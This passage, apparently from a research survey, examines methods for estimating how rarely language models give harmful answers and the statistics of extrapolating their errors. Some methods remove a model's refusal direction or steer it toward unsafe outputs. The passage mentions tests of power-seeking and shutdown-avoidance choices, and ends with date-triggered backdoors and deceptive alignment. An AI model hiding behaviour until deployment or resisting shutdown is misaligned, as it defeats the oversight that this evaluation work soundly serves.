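Another test used no hostile queries, only 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions that set a model up as, for example, a medical or sales assistant. With these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the worst system prompt had a mean log error of 0.06, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. For the share of prompts that led the model to choose the bad option, the errors were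 1.05 and 4.10 respectively. With 100 evaluation prompts, 27% of worst-case forecasts were too low at 10,000 prompts and 17% at 90,000, which fits the remark about growing overestimates. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do in a more open-ended situation.

They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once. When they forecast from 1,000 evaluation queries, the reported error rises only from 1.14 for sets of 10,000 queries to 1.36 for sets of 500,000. But they built the sets larger than 100,000 by reusing queries from the original 100,000, so those sets contain no queries more extreme than the originals.

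Forecasting for billions of queries seems to need more than the "only ... slightly more extrapolation" that Jones and colleagues expect on a logarithmic plot. The ten points fitted from 1,000 queries span one factor of ten in rank. The worst of 90,000 queries lies about two factors of ten beyond those points, and the worst of a billion lies six beyond. On that plot, a forecast for a billion queries would extrapolate three times as far as the test from 1,000 queries did, and twice as far as their longest test, which went from 100 queries to 90,000.

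Small errors at such a scale would also be weaker evidence of a good forecasting method than they seem. In the earlier example, the exponent shrinks by 25% with each tenfold increase in queries. If the true figure were 30%, the forecast would be off by 0.43 powers of ten at 100,000 queries but only 0.36 at a billion, because the forecast and true probabilities would both be approaching 1 by then.

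### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from May 2026, estimates how often a model complies with a given harmful request by using a second version of the model that complies much more readily. The published test used Qwen 3 4B and a copy of it with the internal direction that drives refusals removed.

Before each token, both versions compute their logits, and the method mixes them:

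mixed logits = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe version.

Raising α from 0 to 1 changes the mixture from the less safe model to the original. The mixture generates an answer one token at a time, and each token is added to both models' input before the next is chosen. The method's developers found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, once the rate is well below 1. If the mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.7 and 1% of the time at α = 0.8, extending the line gives 0.1% at α = 0.9 and 0.01% for the original model.

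The full procedure has two stages:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move down in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until at least half of them comply.
2. Move back up, sampling between 13 and 100 answers at each step, until none comply. Fit a line to the logarithms of the nonzero rates and extend it to α = 1.

Stopping at the first zero probably biases the last points upward. If the true rate is 0.3%, 100 answers have a 26% chance of containing at least one compliant answer. In that case, the recorded rate is at least 1%. Otherwise, the point is left out of the fit.

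Logit Path Extrapolation's developers tested it on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They kept the requests that the model refused 100 times out of 100 and sampled 100,000 answers to each. They then scored the estimates by the chance that a random request with at least one compliant answer gets a higher estimate than a random request with none. The method matched brute-force sampling on this measure with up to 30 times fewer answers.

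That is a test of ranking, so the figure of 30 does not measure how accurate the probabilities are. Estimates that were all 1,000 times too high would get the same score. The groups are also somewhat noisy, because a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no compliant answers in the reference runs.

The method also beat importance sampling, but in that comparison importance sampling drew its samples directly from the less safe copy, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use. The less safe copy may also fail in different ways from the original, in which case the line would give the wrong rate.

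### Importance sampling with a steered model

Angell and colleagues also make the model less safe, but they use the altered model for importance sampling, so they don't need to assume a straight line. They steer the model by subtracting its average internal activations on safe examples from the average on unsafe ones, then adding a multiple of the difference to its activations while it writes.

Strong steering produces more harmful answers but makes their weights more uneven. An answer's weight is a product with one factor per token, so small differences compound over a long answer. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original model's, and they switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. Each token after the switch contributes a factor of exactly 1. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switch point on 10%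 of the requests, then use the same settings for all requests.

For most requests, 1,000 samples from the method matched the counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. With brute force, 500 samples would have only a 5% chance of including such an event.

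However, the comparison leaves out every request whose reference is zero, and these are the requests where harmful answers are rarest. For Olmo-3-7B, this omits the 82% of requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 tries. The smallest remaining references are also imprecise. One harmful answer in 10,000 tries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true probability between about one in 400,000 and one in 1,800.

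Angell and colleagues then tested how rewording a request changes the estimate. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request to the model Phi-4, a slight change of wording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. When they used ordinary sampling on the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear sooner. A very low estimate for one wording therefore gives little assurance to a developer whose users will try many.

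They also used the estimates to forecast the worst of n unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and it predicted the results on the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both sets, and the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. The test also compared one set of importance sampling estimates with another, so it would not reveal an error common to both.

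### Copying promising answers

Weighted Ensemble, the method of Liu and colleagues, never alters the model. It is a relative of multilevel splitting that works on partly written answers:

1. Start many answers, each with an equal share of the total weight.
2. Let the model extend each one by a few tokens.
3. Sort the unfinished answers into groups that seem similarly likely to end in the event.
4. Give each group about the same number of places, copying answers in small groups and dropping some from large ones. Divide each group's total weight equally among its members.
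5. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those in which the event occurred.

The estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped, because every group keeps its total weight, but bad grouping makes the estimate noisier. Early in an answer there is little text to judge, so Liu and colleagues first group answers by the model's internal activations and later switch to a harmfulness score.

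The rarest event in Liu and colleagues' main results is a toxic story from TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. Its reference probability is 1.24 in 100,000, from 1,048,576 ordinary samples. That corresponds to 13 toxic stories, so the reference has a standard error of about 28%. They ran each estimator with 40 random seeds and a budget of 14,336 samples, and their best version averaged 1.25 in 100,000. They list this as a relative error of 1.0%, but both numbers are too uncertain to support such close agreement. Individual runs had a standard deviation of 2.07 in 100,000, larger than the probability itself, and the average of 40 runs still has a standard error of about 26%.

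The gain over brute force was also modest. In this test, the best versions did as well as brute force with about twice as many samples. Grouping by the harmfulness score alone did worse than brute force, with a gain of 0.38. Angell and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 3.72 in 100,000 here. Brute force with the same budget would have had a lower one, about 2.9 in 100,000, but would have returned zero 84% of the time.

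Liu and colleagues tested harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per estimate and reference values from 10,000 samples. The three probabilities in the main results are 3.8%, 2.6% and 0.25%. Weighted Ensemble's average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But brute-force sampling could estimate the two more common events about as well with the same number of samples. The spread of the Weighted Ensemble estimates was clearly smaller than brute force would give only at 0.25%, where it was 27% of the true value instead of about 62%.

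A different experiment gives a better reason to use Weighted Ensemble. Liu and colleagues estimated the probability that a story would score above a high toxicity cutoff, then lowered the cutoff and reused the same samples. This raised the probability from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%, because its altered model had learned to produce the most toxic stories and rarely wrote the milder ones that now counted. At the lower cutoff, the Weighted Ensemble versions that used activations had errors of 1% to 2%. Definitions of harm change, and a developer who widened one and reused old importance samples would get a misleadingly low estimate.

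### Checks down to one in a billion

To test much rarer events, Yang and colleagues switched from harmful content to tokens whose probability they could calculate directly. Their estimator, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event and then uses the copy for importance sampling. Training rewards the copy for increasing a stand-in for the event's probability, such as the average log probability of the target token, and penalises it for departing from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty automatically gets stronger if the importance weights become too uneven.

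The stand-in matters because ordinary samples contain almost no examples of the event to learn from, but it doesn't have to match the event exactly. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, a developer could reward delete commands in general. Many of the resulting samples would be harmless failed attempts, which wastes effort but doesn't bias the estimate. A stand-in that misses some ways the event can happen is worse, because the copy may hardly ever produce the event in those ways.

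On GPT-2 Small, Yang and colleagues tested 60 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, in outputs of 10 to 50 tokens. After training, they used only 128 samples per estimate. The 95th percentile of the absolute log error averaged 1.17, so for a typical token, 95% of estimates were within a factor of 15. The error stayed about the same from one band of rarity to the next. Of all the tests on multi-token outputs, this one comes closest to measuring error across a full range of rarities.

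The savings in computation are large even after counting the 38,400 outputs that each copy trains on, which brute force doesn't need. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the median saving was a factor of 5,670 when 95% of estimates had to be within a factor of ten. Gemma-2, which is about 20 times larger than GPT-2 Small, needed more samples to reach this accuracy. For ten-token outputs and events between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, it needed about 1,445, compared with 349 for GPT-2 Small.

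Results were weaker when the event required three tokens. If the tokens could come in any order, the number of samples needed rose from 256 for an event with a probability of 6.6 in 1,000 to 4,096 for one with a probability of 3.7 in a million. The method was 11 times more efficient than brute force for the rarest of these events, but much less efficient for the most common ones. Real failures can usually happen in many more ways than three tokens in any order can, so the flat trend for single tokens may not hold for them.

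Dorman and colleagues applied transition path sampling, a method from physics, to the language model TinyStories-8M. The method takes a finished story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version so that stories with extreme scores come up more often. Combining runs with different strengths of this bias gives the original distribution of scores, far into its tails. One of the scores was a readability index, which is high when words and sentences are long.

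For comparison, Dorman and colleagues drew 4.2 million stories by ordinary sampling, enough to expect ten hits at a probability of 2.4 in a million. For rarer events, they had only internal checks. Doubling the number of steps changed some tail estimates by almost their full size, and they conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. Many of the sampled stories with the worst readability scores contained one syllable repeated dozens of times rather than difficult prose.

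Yang and colleagues later tried this method on their token events. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. A larger budget might have found some, because they gave the method only 1.38 times the computation of one of their own estimates, far less than Dorman and colleagues used to generate roughly 8 million stories.

### How far below ordinary sampling the checks reach

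The last column of this table compares the lowest probability that each test could check with the probability at which brute-force sampling would produce one hit on average, using as many samples as the estimator did. The Gumbel-tail method forecasts a different quantity, so its entry compares numbers of queries.

| Method | Event | Estimator's budget | Reference | Rarest level checked | Times rarer than one expected hit |
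|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail (Jones and colleagues) | Fixed harmful sentence | 100 to 1,000 queries | Exact probabilities | Worst of 90,000 queries | 90 to 900 times as many queries |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Compliance with a harmful request | At most 2,200 answers | 100,000 answers | 1 in 100,000 (ranking only) | At least 45 |
| Steered importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Harmful answer | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
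| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Toxic story | 14,336 stories | 1,048,576 stories | 1 in 81,000 | 6 |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Chosen token appears | 38,528 outputs, with training | Sums of token probabilities | About 1 in a billion | 26,000 |
| Transition path sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Extreme readability or likelihood | About 8 million stories | 4.2 million stories | About 2 in a million | None |

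Only Iterative Unalignment has passed a check at probabilities thousands of times lower than ordinary sampling can measure, and that check used harmless tokens and an unusually good guide for the search. For harmful answers to realistic requests, estimates have been checked against actual probabilities only down to about one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues' estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 is 20 million times smaller. It might be accurate, but no reference probability is low enough to check it against.

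## How is an error trend extrapolated, and how far can it be trusted?

A tester can judge an estimate as low as the one for Phi-4 only by measuring the estimator's errors on more common events and extrapolating the trend. The fitting is ordinary regression, but the result is harder to trust because it depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and events common enough to count give little evidence of that shape at greater rarity.

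### Fitting the line

Each target on the ladder supplies two numbers. One is its rarity, x = log₁₀(1/q), which is 5 for one in 100,000 and 9 for one in a billion. The other is the estimator's signed log error, e. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the line e = a + bx by least squares. The slope b is the change in error with each tenfold step in rarity.
2. Give each target the weight w = 1/(s² + r²). Here s is the spread of errors among equally rare targets, and r is the noise in the reference, which is about 0.43/√k for a reference based on k hits.
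3. Fit a second line to the size of the residuals, in case the spread s also changes with rarity.
4. Fit the share of zero estimates separately.
5. Predict the error at the target's rarity, x₀, with a 95% interval of

a + bx₀ ± t × √(s² + 1/W + (x₀ − x̄)²/S).

W is the sum of the weights, x̄ is the weighted average rarity, S is the weighted sum of (x − x̄)², and t is about 2 when there are many targets. If the spread changes with rarity, s in this formula is the spread projected to x₀.

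The weights matter little if s is 1, since a reference with ten hits has a noise of 0.14, which lowers a target's weight by only 2%. Using the same reference for both x and e creates a false upward slope, because a reference that is too low by chance makes the target look rarer and the estimate look too high. Using one half of the reference runs to compute x and the other half to compute e avoids this.

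The last term in the formula makes the interval widen with distance from the observed rungs. The table shows the half-width in powers of ten for targets spread evenly between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, with s equal to 1:

| Targets on the ladder | At 1 in 10 million | At 1 in a billion | At 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

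With 400 targets, the interval at one in a trillion is hardly wider than at the centre of the ladder. This understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes the trend is straight, and more targets only reduce the uncertainty about the line's slope and height. Suppose the true trend also contains a slight bend, 0.05 × (x − 7)². On the ladder, the bend moves errors by at most 0.13 from the best straight line, and a standard test on 400 targets would detect it only about one time in five. At one in a trillion, it moves the error by 1.2, or a factor of 15.

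The 400 targets may also be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. QLD uses the same recorded activations for every token, so its errors are partly correlated. The errors also depend on the kind of input. On the one-layer model, QLD's symmetric loss in Parulekar and Liu's results ranges from 27 on English words to 126 on Python variable names. For predicting the error on a new kind of input, the benchmark provides closer to eight observations than 2,000.

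### Correcting the estimate or widening the interval

The tester can use the fitted line to correct a new estimate. The target's rarity is unknown, so the tester has to solve for it. If the estimator's output is y on the log₁₀ scale, then y = −x + a + bx, which gives

x = (a − y)/(1 − b).

Suppose an estimator is accurate at one in 100,000 and its error rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in rarity. Then b is 0.5 and a is −2.5. An output of one in a million gives x = 3.5/0.5 = 7, so the corrected estimate is one in 10 million.

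Dividing by 1 − b also magnifies the noise. In this example, a spread of 1 in the estimator's errors becomes a spread of 2 in the corrected estimates. As b approaches 1, the estimator's output hardly changes with rarity, so the correction becomes useless. The power c in Wu and Hilton's formula is the same kind of correction, with c = 1/(1 − b), but here the tester fits it only on more common events.

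The alternative is to keep the central estimate and widen its interval until it includes the projected error. This is less precise, but it avoids shifting the estimate based on a trend that may not continue.

### A worked example

Parulekar and Liu's losses in five bands of rarity can be used to try this, but only roughly, because they are average losses rather than signed errors. Parulekar and Liu did not fit trends to these losses, so the fits below are new calculations. They place each band at its midpoint on the log scale and weight all bands equally. Each fit is a line relating the logarithm of the loss to the logarithm of the number of reference hits. The fits use only the three most common bands, and the two rarest are left to test the predictions.

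| Probability at midpoint | QLD, 1 layer: measured | QLD: fitted line | GA-AMLS, 2 layers: measured | GA-AMLS: fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,160 in a billion | 14.4 | 14.1 | 89.2 | 82.7 |
| 147 in a billion | 34.3 | 36.5 | 28.4 | 34.1 |
| 23 in a billion | 72.8 | 70.2 | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| 7.4 in a billion (held out) | 96.1 | 106 | 17.4 | 12.7 |
| 2.3 in a billion (held out) | 138.6 | 159 | 18.5 | 8.7 |
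| 1 in a trillion (projected) | unknown | 2,490 | unknown | 0.67 |

QLD's fitted loss grows 2.3-fold with each tenfold increase in rarity. The fitted line predicts the losses in the two held-out bands well, overshooting by 10% and 15%. Extending it to a rarity of one in a trillion gives a loss of about 2,490.

A projection from a line through three points is very uncertain, however. The 95% prediction interval at one in a trillion runs from about 53 to 117,000. Refitting the line to all five bands lowers the projection to 1,930 and narrows the interval to between 1,230 and 3,050. This narrower interval assumes that the line stays straight for more than three further powers of ten.

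To turn a loss into an error, suppose that every estimate is wrong by the same factor m. The loss is then

2(√m + 1/√m) − 4.

A loss of 2,490 corresponds to an overestimate by a factor of m ≈ 1.6 million, so QLD would estimate the probability of a one-in-a-trillion event as about 1.6 in a million. The fit to all five bands gives a factor of about 940,000 instead.

The loss would also need adjusting to be used at that rarity. Its constant ε is 3.5 in a trillion, more than three times the probability being estimated, so an estimate of zero would get a loss of 0.07, which is close to perfect.

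### Why an average loss is not a typical error

For large overestimates, the loss grows like the square root of m, so a few targets with very large errors can dominate the average. If the log errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the factor m implied by the average loss is about exp(1.33s²) times the median error. In the rarest band, QLD's loss of 138.6 implies a factor of about 5,000. Parulekar and Liu measured values of s from 0.6 to 1.8. The median error would be about 3,200 at the low end of that range and about 70 at the high end. Dividing every QLD estimate by 5,000 could therefore make most of them far too low.

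The average loss can rise even if the typical error doesn't. A constant median error of about 50-fold, with a spread that grew from 0.6 to 1.9, would produce the same increase in loss between QLD's most common and rarest bands. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because QLD's scatter plots show overestimates growing with rarity. But a tester can't determine from the average loss alone whether to shift the estimates to correct a growing bias or widen the interval to account for a growing spread.

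### A trend that implies improvement

For GA-AMLS on the two-layer model, the fitted loss falls as events get rarer. On the fitted line, the estimator is off by a factor of about 1,900 for the most common targets but only about 3 for targets with a probability of one in a trillion. Nothing about the method would explain this apparent improvement, since its fitted distribution should match the real activations less well further into the tail.

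The falling loss probably has more to do with near-total misses being penalized less on rarer targets. In this case, the problem is visible in the held-out bands, because the measured loss in the rarest band is more than twice the prediction and has stopped falling. A tester who fitted all five bands would still project a loss of 2.3, or an error of about eightfold. A projected improvement needs to be explained by how the estimator works. Without such an explanation, it is safer to assume that the error at the target is at least as large as on the rarest rung.

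### Choosing the curve

The choice of curve can matter more than the noise in the data. Fitting a straight line to QLD's loss itself, instead of its logarithm, predicts 81 and 96 for the held-out bands, which is 15% and 31% too low. That is worse than the logarithmic fit but not absurd. At one in a trillion, the straight line gives a loss of 193, which implies an error of about 10,000-fold, compared with 1.6 million-fold for the logarithmic fit. The two curves differ by less than a factor of two on the rarest band, but the errors they project differ by a factor of 160.

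Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They wanted to predict the share of tasks a model solves, or of harmful requests it answers, at least once in k attempts, using far fewer attempts. The usual approach is to estimate this share for small k and fit a straight line on log scales. They found these lines extrapolated badly and often predicted success rates above 100%.

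Some of their objections apply to any fitted trend. The points on the line all come from the same samples, so they are not independent. They also differ greatly in precision, but ordinary least squares treats them as equally reliable. For a task with a 1% success rate and 100 recorded attempts, the standard deviation is 0.01 for the estimated chance of success in one attempt and 0.48 for the estimated chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

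Their most worrying objection is that a term too small to notice at first can dominate later. Suppose the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/k + 0.01/k^0.25. At ten attempts, the second term makes up 5% of the total. At a million attempts, it makes up 99.7%, and a forecast from the first term alone is about 300 times too low. More precise measurements of the early points would help only if they revealed the second term.

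Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the success rates of individual tasks and calculated the share from that. On coding, mathematics and harmful-request datasets, their predictions were closer than those of the older methods to the results from 10,000 attempts per task. The equivalent for a rarity ladder is to model the errors of individual targets, including their spread and the zeros, instead of drawing a line through band averages. This avoids some mistakes, but the chosen distribution can still be wrong. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction may not converge to the true value even with unlimited samples.

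The estimator's theory is a better guide to choosing a curve than the fit alone. A straight line suits a Gaussian method that misjudges only the spread of the logits. An importance sampler needs a model of its hit rate, because a line fitted to its nonzero errors would miss the estimates falling to zero. QLD has a smallest nonzero output. With the benchmark's budget, its estimate for a one-in-a-trillion event must be either zero or at least 230 times too high. The tester should choose the curve before looking at the held-out rungs.

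### Threshold-stability checks

Statisticians who study floods and market crashes also have to extrapolate beyond their data. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee about them needs an additional assumption. Extreme value theory offers a fairly mild one. For most well-known distributions, the chance of exceeding a high threshold u by more than z, once u has been passed, is approximately

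(1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale σ determines how quickly the probability falls, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a maximum value.

If the formula holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). The analyst can test for this property, called threshold stability, by refitting the formula at higher and higher thresholds and checking whether ξ stays the same. If ξ keeps drifting, the data do not yet follow the pattern that the analyst wants to extend.

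A tester can do much the same with an error trend by dropping the commonest rungs and refitting. The next table does this for the losses in the worked example:

| Bands used | QLD: change in loss per tenfold step | QLD: loss at 1 in a trillion | GA-AMLS: change in loss per tenfold step | GA-AMLS: loss at 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | × 2.2 | 1,930 | × 0.58 | 2.3 |
| Four rarest | × 2.2 | 1,890 | × 0.77 | 7.1 |
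| Three rarest | × 1.9 | 1,190 | × 0.89 | 12 |

QLD's slope is fairly stable. GA-AMLS's apparent improvement shrinks from row to row and has nearly disappeared by the last, so the trend over all five bands is a poor basis for a projection.

Passing such a check is weaker evidence than failing it. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold. They warn that the estimates in a stability plot use overlapping data and give no assurance that the model fits. An automated version of the check, which accepts the lowest threshold consistent with all higher ones, tends to choose very low thresholds. Scarce data make this worse, because estimates with wide error bars are more likely to look consistent. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) also describes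 reading these plots as subjective.

Belzile and Davison's rainfall data from Padova show how much the threshold can depend on the procedure used to select it. One automated method selected 13.58 mm, the lowest candidate, even though its fitted line lay below every point above 40 mm. That threshold leaves 663 observations for the fit. Another method selected 47.6 mm, which leaves 54.

A parameter can also look stable without having reached its final value. For a Gaussian, ξ should approach zero as the threshold rises, but it does so extremely slowly, and fits to real samples give a negative value. The fitted tail then has a maximum, which the Gaussian lacks. This may do no harm when extrapolating a short distance, but beyond that maximum the fit assigns zero probability to events that can happen. More generally, *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) notes that the relative error of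 an extreme value fit can grow without limit in the tail.

How far is it safe to extrapolate, then? Even when the formula is right, the error grows with distance. *High-Dimensional Extreme Quantile Regression* (2024) gives a rate for the relative error of an extrapolated quantile, which is the level that a quantity exceeds with a given small probability. In the simplest setting, the rate is

ln(p₀/p)/√k,

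where p₀ is the share of the data in the tail fit, p is the target probability and k is the number of observations in the tail. Extrapolating over six powers of ten instead of three doubles the error, and offsetting that takes four times as many tail observations.

The formula's own inaccuracy imposes another limit. According to Buriticá and Engelke's *Progression* (2024), how far extrapolation can go depends on a second-order condition, which measures how quickly the real tail approaches the formula. Belzile and Davison report that the functions involved are extremely hard to estimate and seem impossible to exploit in data analysis. An analyst therefore usually can't calculate how far beyond the data it is safe to extrapolate. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) calls relying on the theory in practice "an act of faith."

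Extrapolating an error trend has less theoretical support than extrapolating with extreme value theory, which is based on a theorem about the tails of distributions. No comparable theorem shows that an arbitrary estimator's log error must be linear in log rarity.

### Trends learned on other events

A correction also assumes that the new event resembles the events used to fit the trend. QLD usually overestimates, so a trend fitted to most of the benchmark would lead the tester to lower its estimates. But QLD also badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens on hexadecimal text. Suppose it gives one in 10 million for an event whose true probability is one in a million. Dividing that estimate by 1,000 would turn a tenfold underestimate into a 10,000-fold one.

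Averaging over many targets does not remove this risk, because a developer usually cares about one particular failure. The interval should include the wide spread between targets, even when the average trend is known precisely. If the ladder contains several kinds of input, the tester should also leave out one kind at a time and predict its errors from the rest, to see how well the trend transfers to an unfamiliar kind.

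Using a doubtful trend to raise the estimated probability of a dangerous failure may cause a false alarm, but using one to lower it may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. It is therefore reasonable to demand much stronger evidence for a downward correction, and to report the raw estimate next to the corrected one in either case.

### What the deepest rungs can test

Holding out the rarest levels is still the most direct test of an extrapolation. In a similar test, Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from only 900, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

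The test should cover a distance similar to that of the final projection. In the QLD example, the rarest held-out band is only one power of ten beyond the last fitted band, while one in a trillion is 4.4 powers of ten beyond it. Testers can lengthen the test with little extra work by adding rungs for more common events. If the references go down to one in a billion and the ladder starts at one in 1,000, the tester can fit the first three powers of ten and predict the next three. A projection to one in a trillion then covers another three. However, very common events may follow a different trend, which the stability check can help detect.

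The held-out rungs are also where the reference values are noisiest and most affected by selection, so a small prediction error there may not mean the trend is wrong. These rungs can provide a fair test only once. A tester who tries ten curves and keeps the one that best predicts the deepest rungs has used those rungs for fitting, and needs new ones to test the chosen curve.

Even a well-designed hold-out test shows only that the trend continued down to the lowest failure rate that can be checked by counting. It can reject a bad curve, as it did for GA-AMLS, but many curves that agree down to one in a billion diverge below that. The estimator may run out of samples or reach its smallest possible output just below the lowest rate checked. The failures may also begin to have a second cause, which would not affect any of the errors measured at higher rates.

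## Why can the trend fail when the rarest outputs have a different cause?

Suppose a developer scores a chatbot's answers for toxicity and counts any answer above a cutoff as a failure. Most high-scoring answers come from heated conversations, and fewer of them count as failures as the cutoff rises. But one odd string of characters makes the model repeat a slur until it reaches its length limit, and that answer scores above any cutoff. The string therefore causes a negligible share of the failures at a low cutoff but nearly all of them at a high enough one.

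Real models can behave a little like this. For example, many of the least readable stories that Dorman and colleagues found just repeated one syllable dozens of times. An estimator that works well on heated conversations may miss the odd string completely, and its errors at low cutoffs may not show that it will.

### A failure with two causes

Let p be the rate of failures from the ordinary cause, which falls as the cutoff rises. Let w be the rate of failures from a hidden cause, which is the same at every cutoff. If the two almost never coincide, the true probability of failure is

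q = p + w.

Now suppose that an estimator is exactly right about the ordinary cause and misses the hidden one, so that it outputs p. Its signed log error is

log₁₀(p/(p + w)) = −log₁₀(1 + w/p).

The table shows this error when w is one in 10 billion. The last column gives the noise in a reference estimate from 2³² draws, the number Wu and Hilton used in their benchmark. Both the error and the noise are on the log scale.

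| Ordinary rate p | True probability q | Signed log error | Noise in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.00001 in 100,000 | −0.000004 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.001 in 10 million | −0.0004 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.01 in 100 million | −0.004 | 0.07 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.1 in a billion | −0.04 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 2 in 10 billion | −0.3 | too few hits |
| 1 in a trillion | 101 in a trillion | −2.0 | too few hits |

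The estimator appears to have almost no error at every level of rarity the tester can check, so a line fitted to those errors predicts an error of about zero at any rarity. But when the ordinary rate is one in a trillion, the estimate is 101 times too low.

The error grows tenfold each time p falls tenfold, so a tester with perfect references could spot the pattern early. But with 2³² draws, the noise is still about five times the error when p is one in a billion, already slightly below the sampling limit.

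The usual fitted curve could not describe this error anyway, because it relates the error to the true probability, q, which never falls below w here. As the cutoff rises, q settles at one in 10 billion while the estimator's output keeps falling, so the error grows without limit even though q barely changes.

### How large a hidden cause must be to show up

With N reference draws, the tester expects Np failures from the ordinary cause and Nw from the hidden one. The ordinary count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(Np). The extra failures exceed two standard deviations when Nw > 2√(Np), which means

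w > 2√(p/N).

For N = 2³², the limits are:

| Ordinary rate p | Ordinary failures expected | Standard deviation | Smallest w that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 42,950 | 207 | 97 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 4,295 | 66 | 31 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 429 | 21 | 9.7 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 43 | 6.6 | 3.1 in a billion |
| 2.3 in a billion | 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 in a billion |

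A hidden cause with a probability of one in 100 million adds 43 failures at every cutoff. That is barely noticeable when p is one in 10 million, but it doubles the count when p is one in 100 million. A hidden cause with a probability of one in 10 billion adds 0.43 failures on average, which is too few to notice on any usable rung.

Even these limits are optimistic. A cause exactly at the limit would go unnoticed about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the count as to raise it. The calculation also assumes the tester knows p exactly. In practice the tester has to estimate p, and the errors of QLD and GA-AMLS varied from one target to another by at least a factor of four, so a discrepancy of 10% or even 50% would look like part of that variation. If w is large, the tester can notice it without an estimator, because the count stops falling as the cutoff rises.

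Ordinary failures make the hidden cause harder to find. At a cutoff where p is one in 100 million, detecting a w of one in 10 billion would take about 4 trillion draws. At a cutoff so strict that ordinary failures practically never happen, 30 billion draws would have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure, and one would be enough to reveal the hidden cause. But 30 billion is seven times the number of draws in each of the benchmark's references.

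A rising cutoff is the favourable case because every rung includes the failure that the developer is worried about. On a ladder of sorted tokens, the hidden cause of a harmful answer may not affect any of the tokens, so even a large w might not show up in the measured errors.

If 2³² draws contain no failures at the strict cutoff, the 3/n bound from counting puts q below 7 in 10 billion with 95% confidence, whatever the cause. An estimator that did well on the ladder may support a much lower figure for failures from the ordinary cause, such as one in a trillion, but it does not lower the bound on w. At 2.5 billion messages a day, one in a trillion would mean a failure every 400 days, while the bound allows nearly two a day.

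The developer can therefore apply the lower figure to the whole failure only if there is some other, strong reason to rule out a hidden cause. Even a 1% chance of a hidden cause that produces the failure with a probability of one in 10 billion would add one in a trillion to the expected failure rate, as much as all the ordinary failures together.

### Dates, triggers and hashes

The odd string in the opening example was an accident, but safety researchers worry most about models that behave differently once they recognise some condition. In Hilton's toy example, a model works out the current year from every input. If the year is earlier than 2032, it behaves exactly as its developers want, and otherwise it does something completely different. Changing the dates on newspaper articles might not be enough to trigger the different behaviour, because an intelligent system could spot other details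 that do not fit.

In this example, w is the share of test inputs from which the model infers that it is 2032. Safety training could make ordinary failures rarer year after year without affecting w. When 2032 arrives, almost every input will meet the condition and the failure will become routine.

The general worry is deceptive alignment, which Wu and Hilton describe as the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. To detect it, they suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a very wide range of inputs, defining catastrophe so strictly that the model could not cause one by accident.

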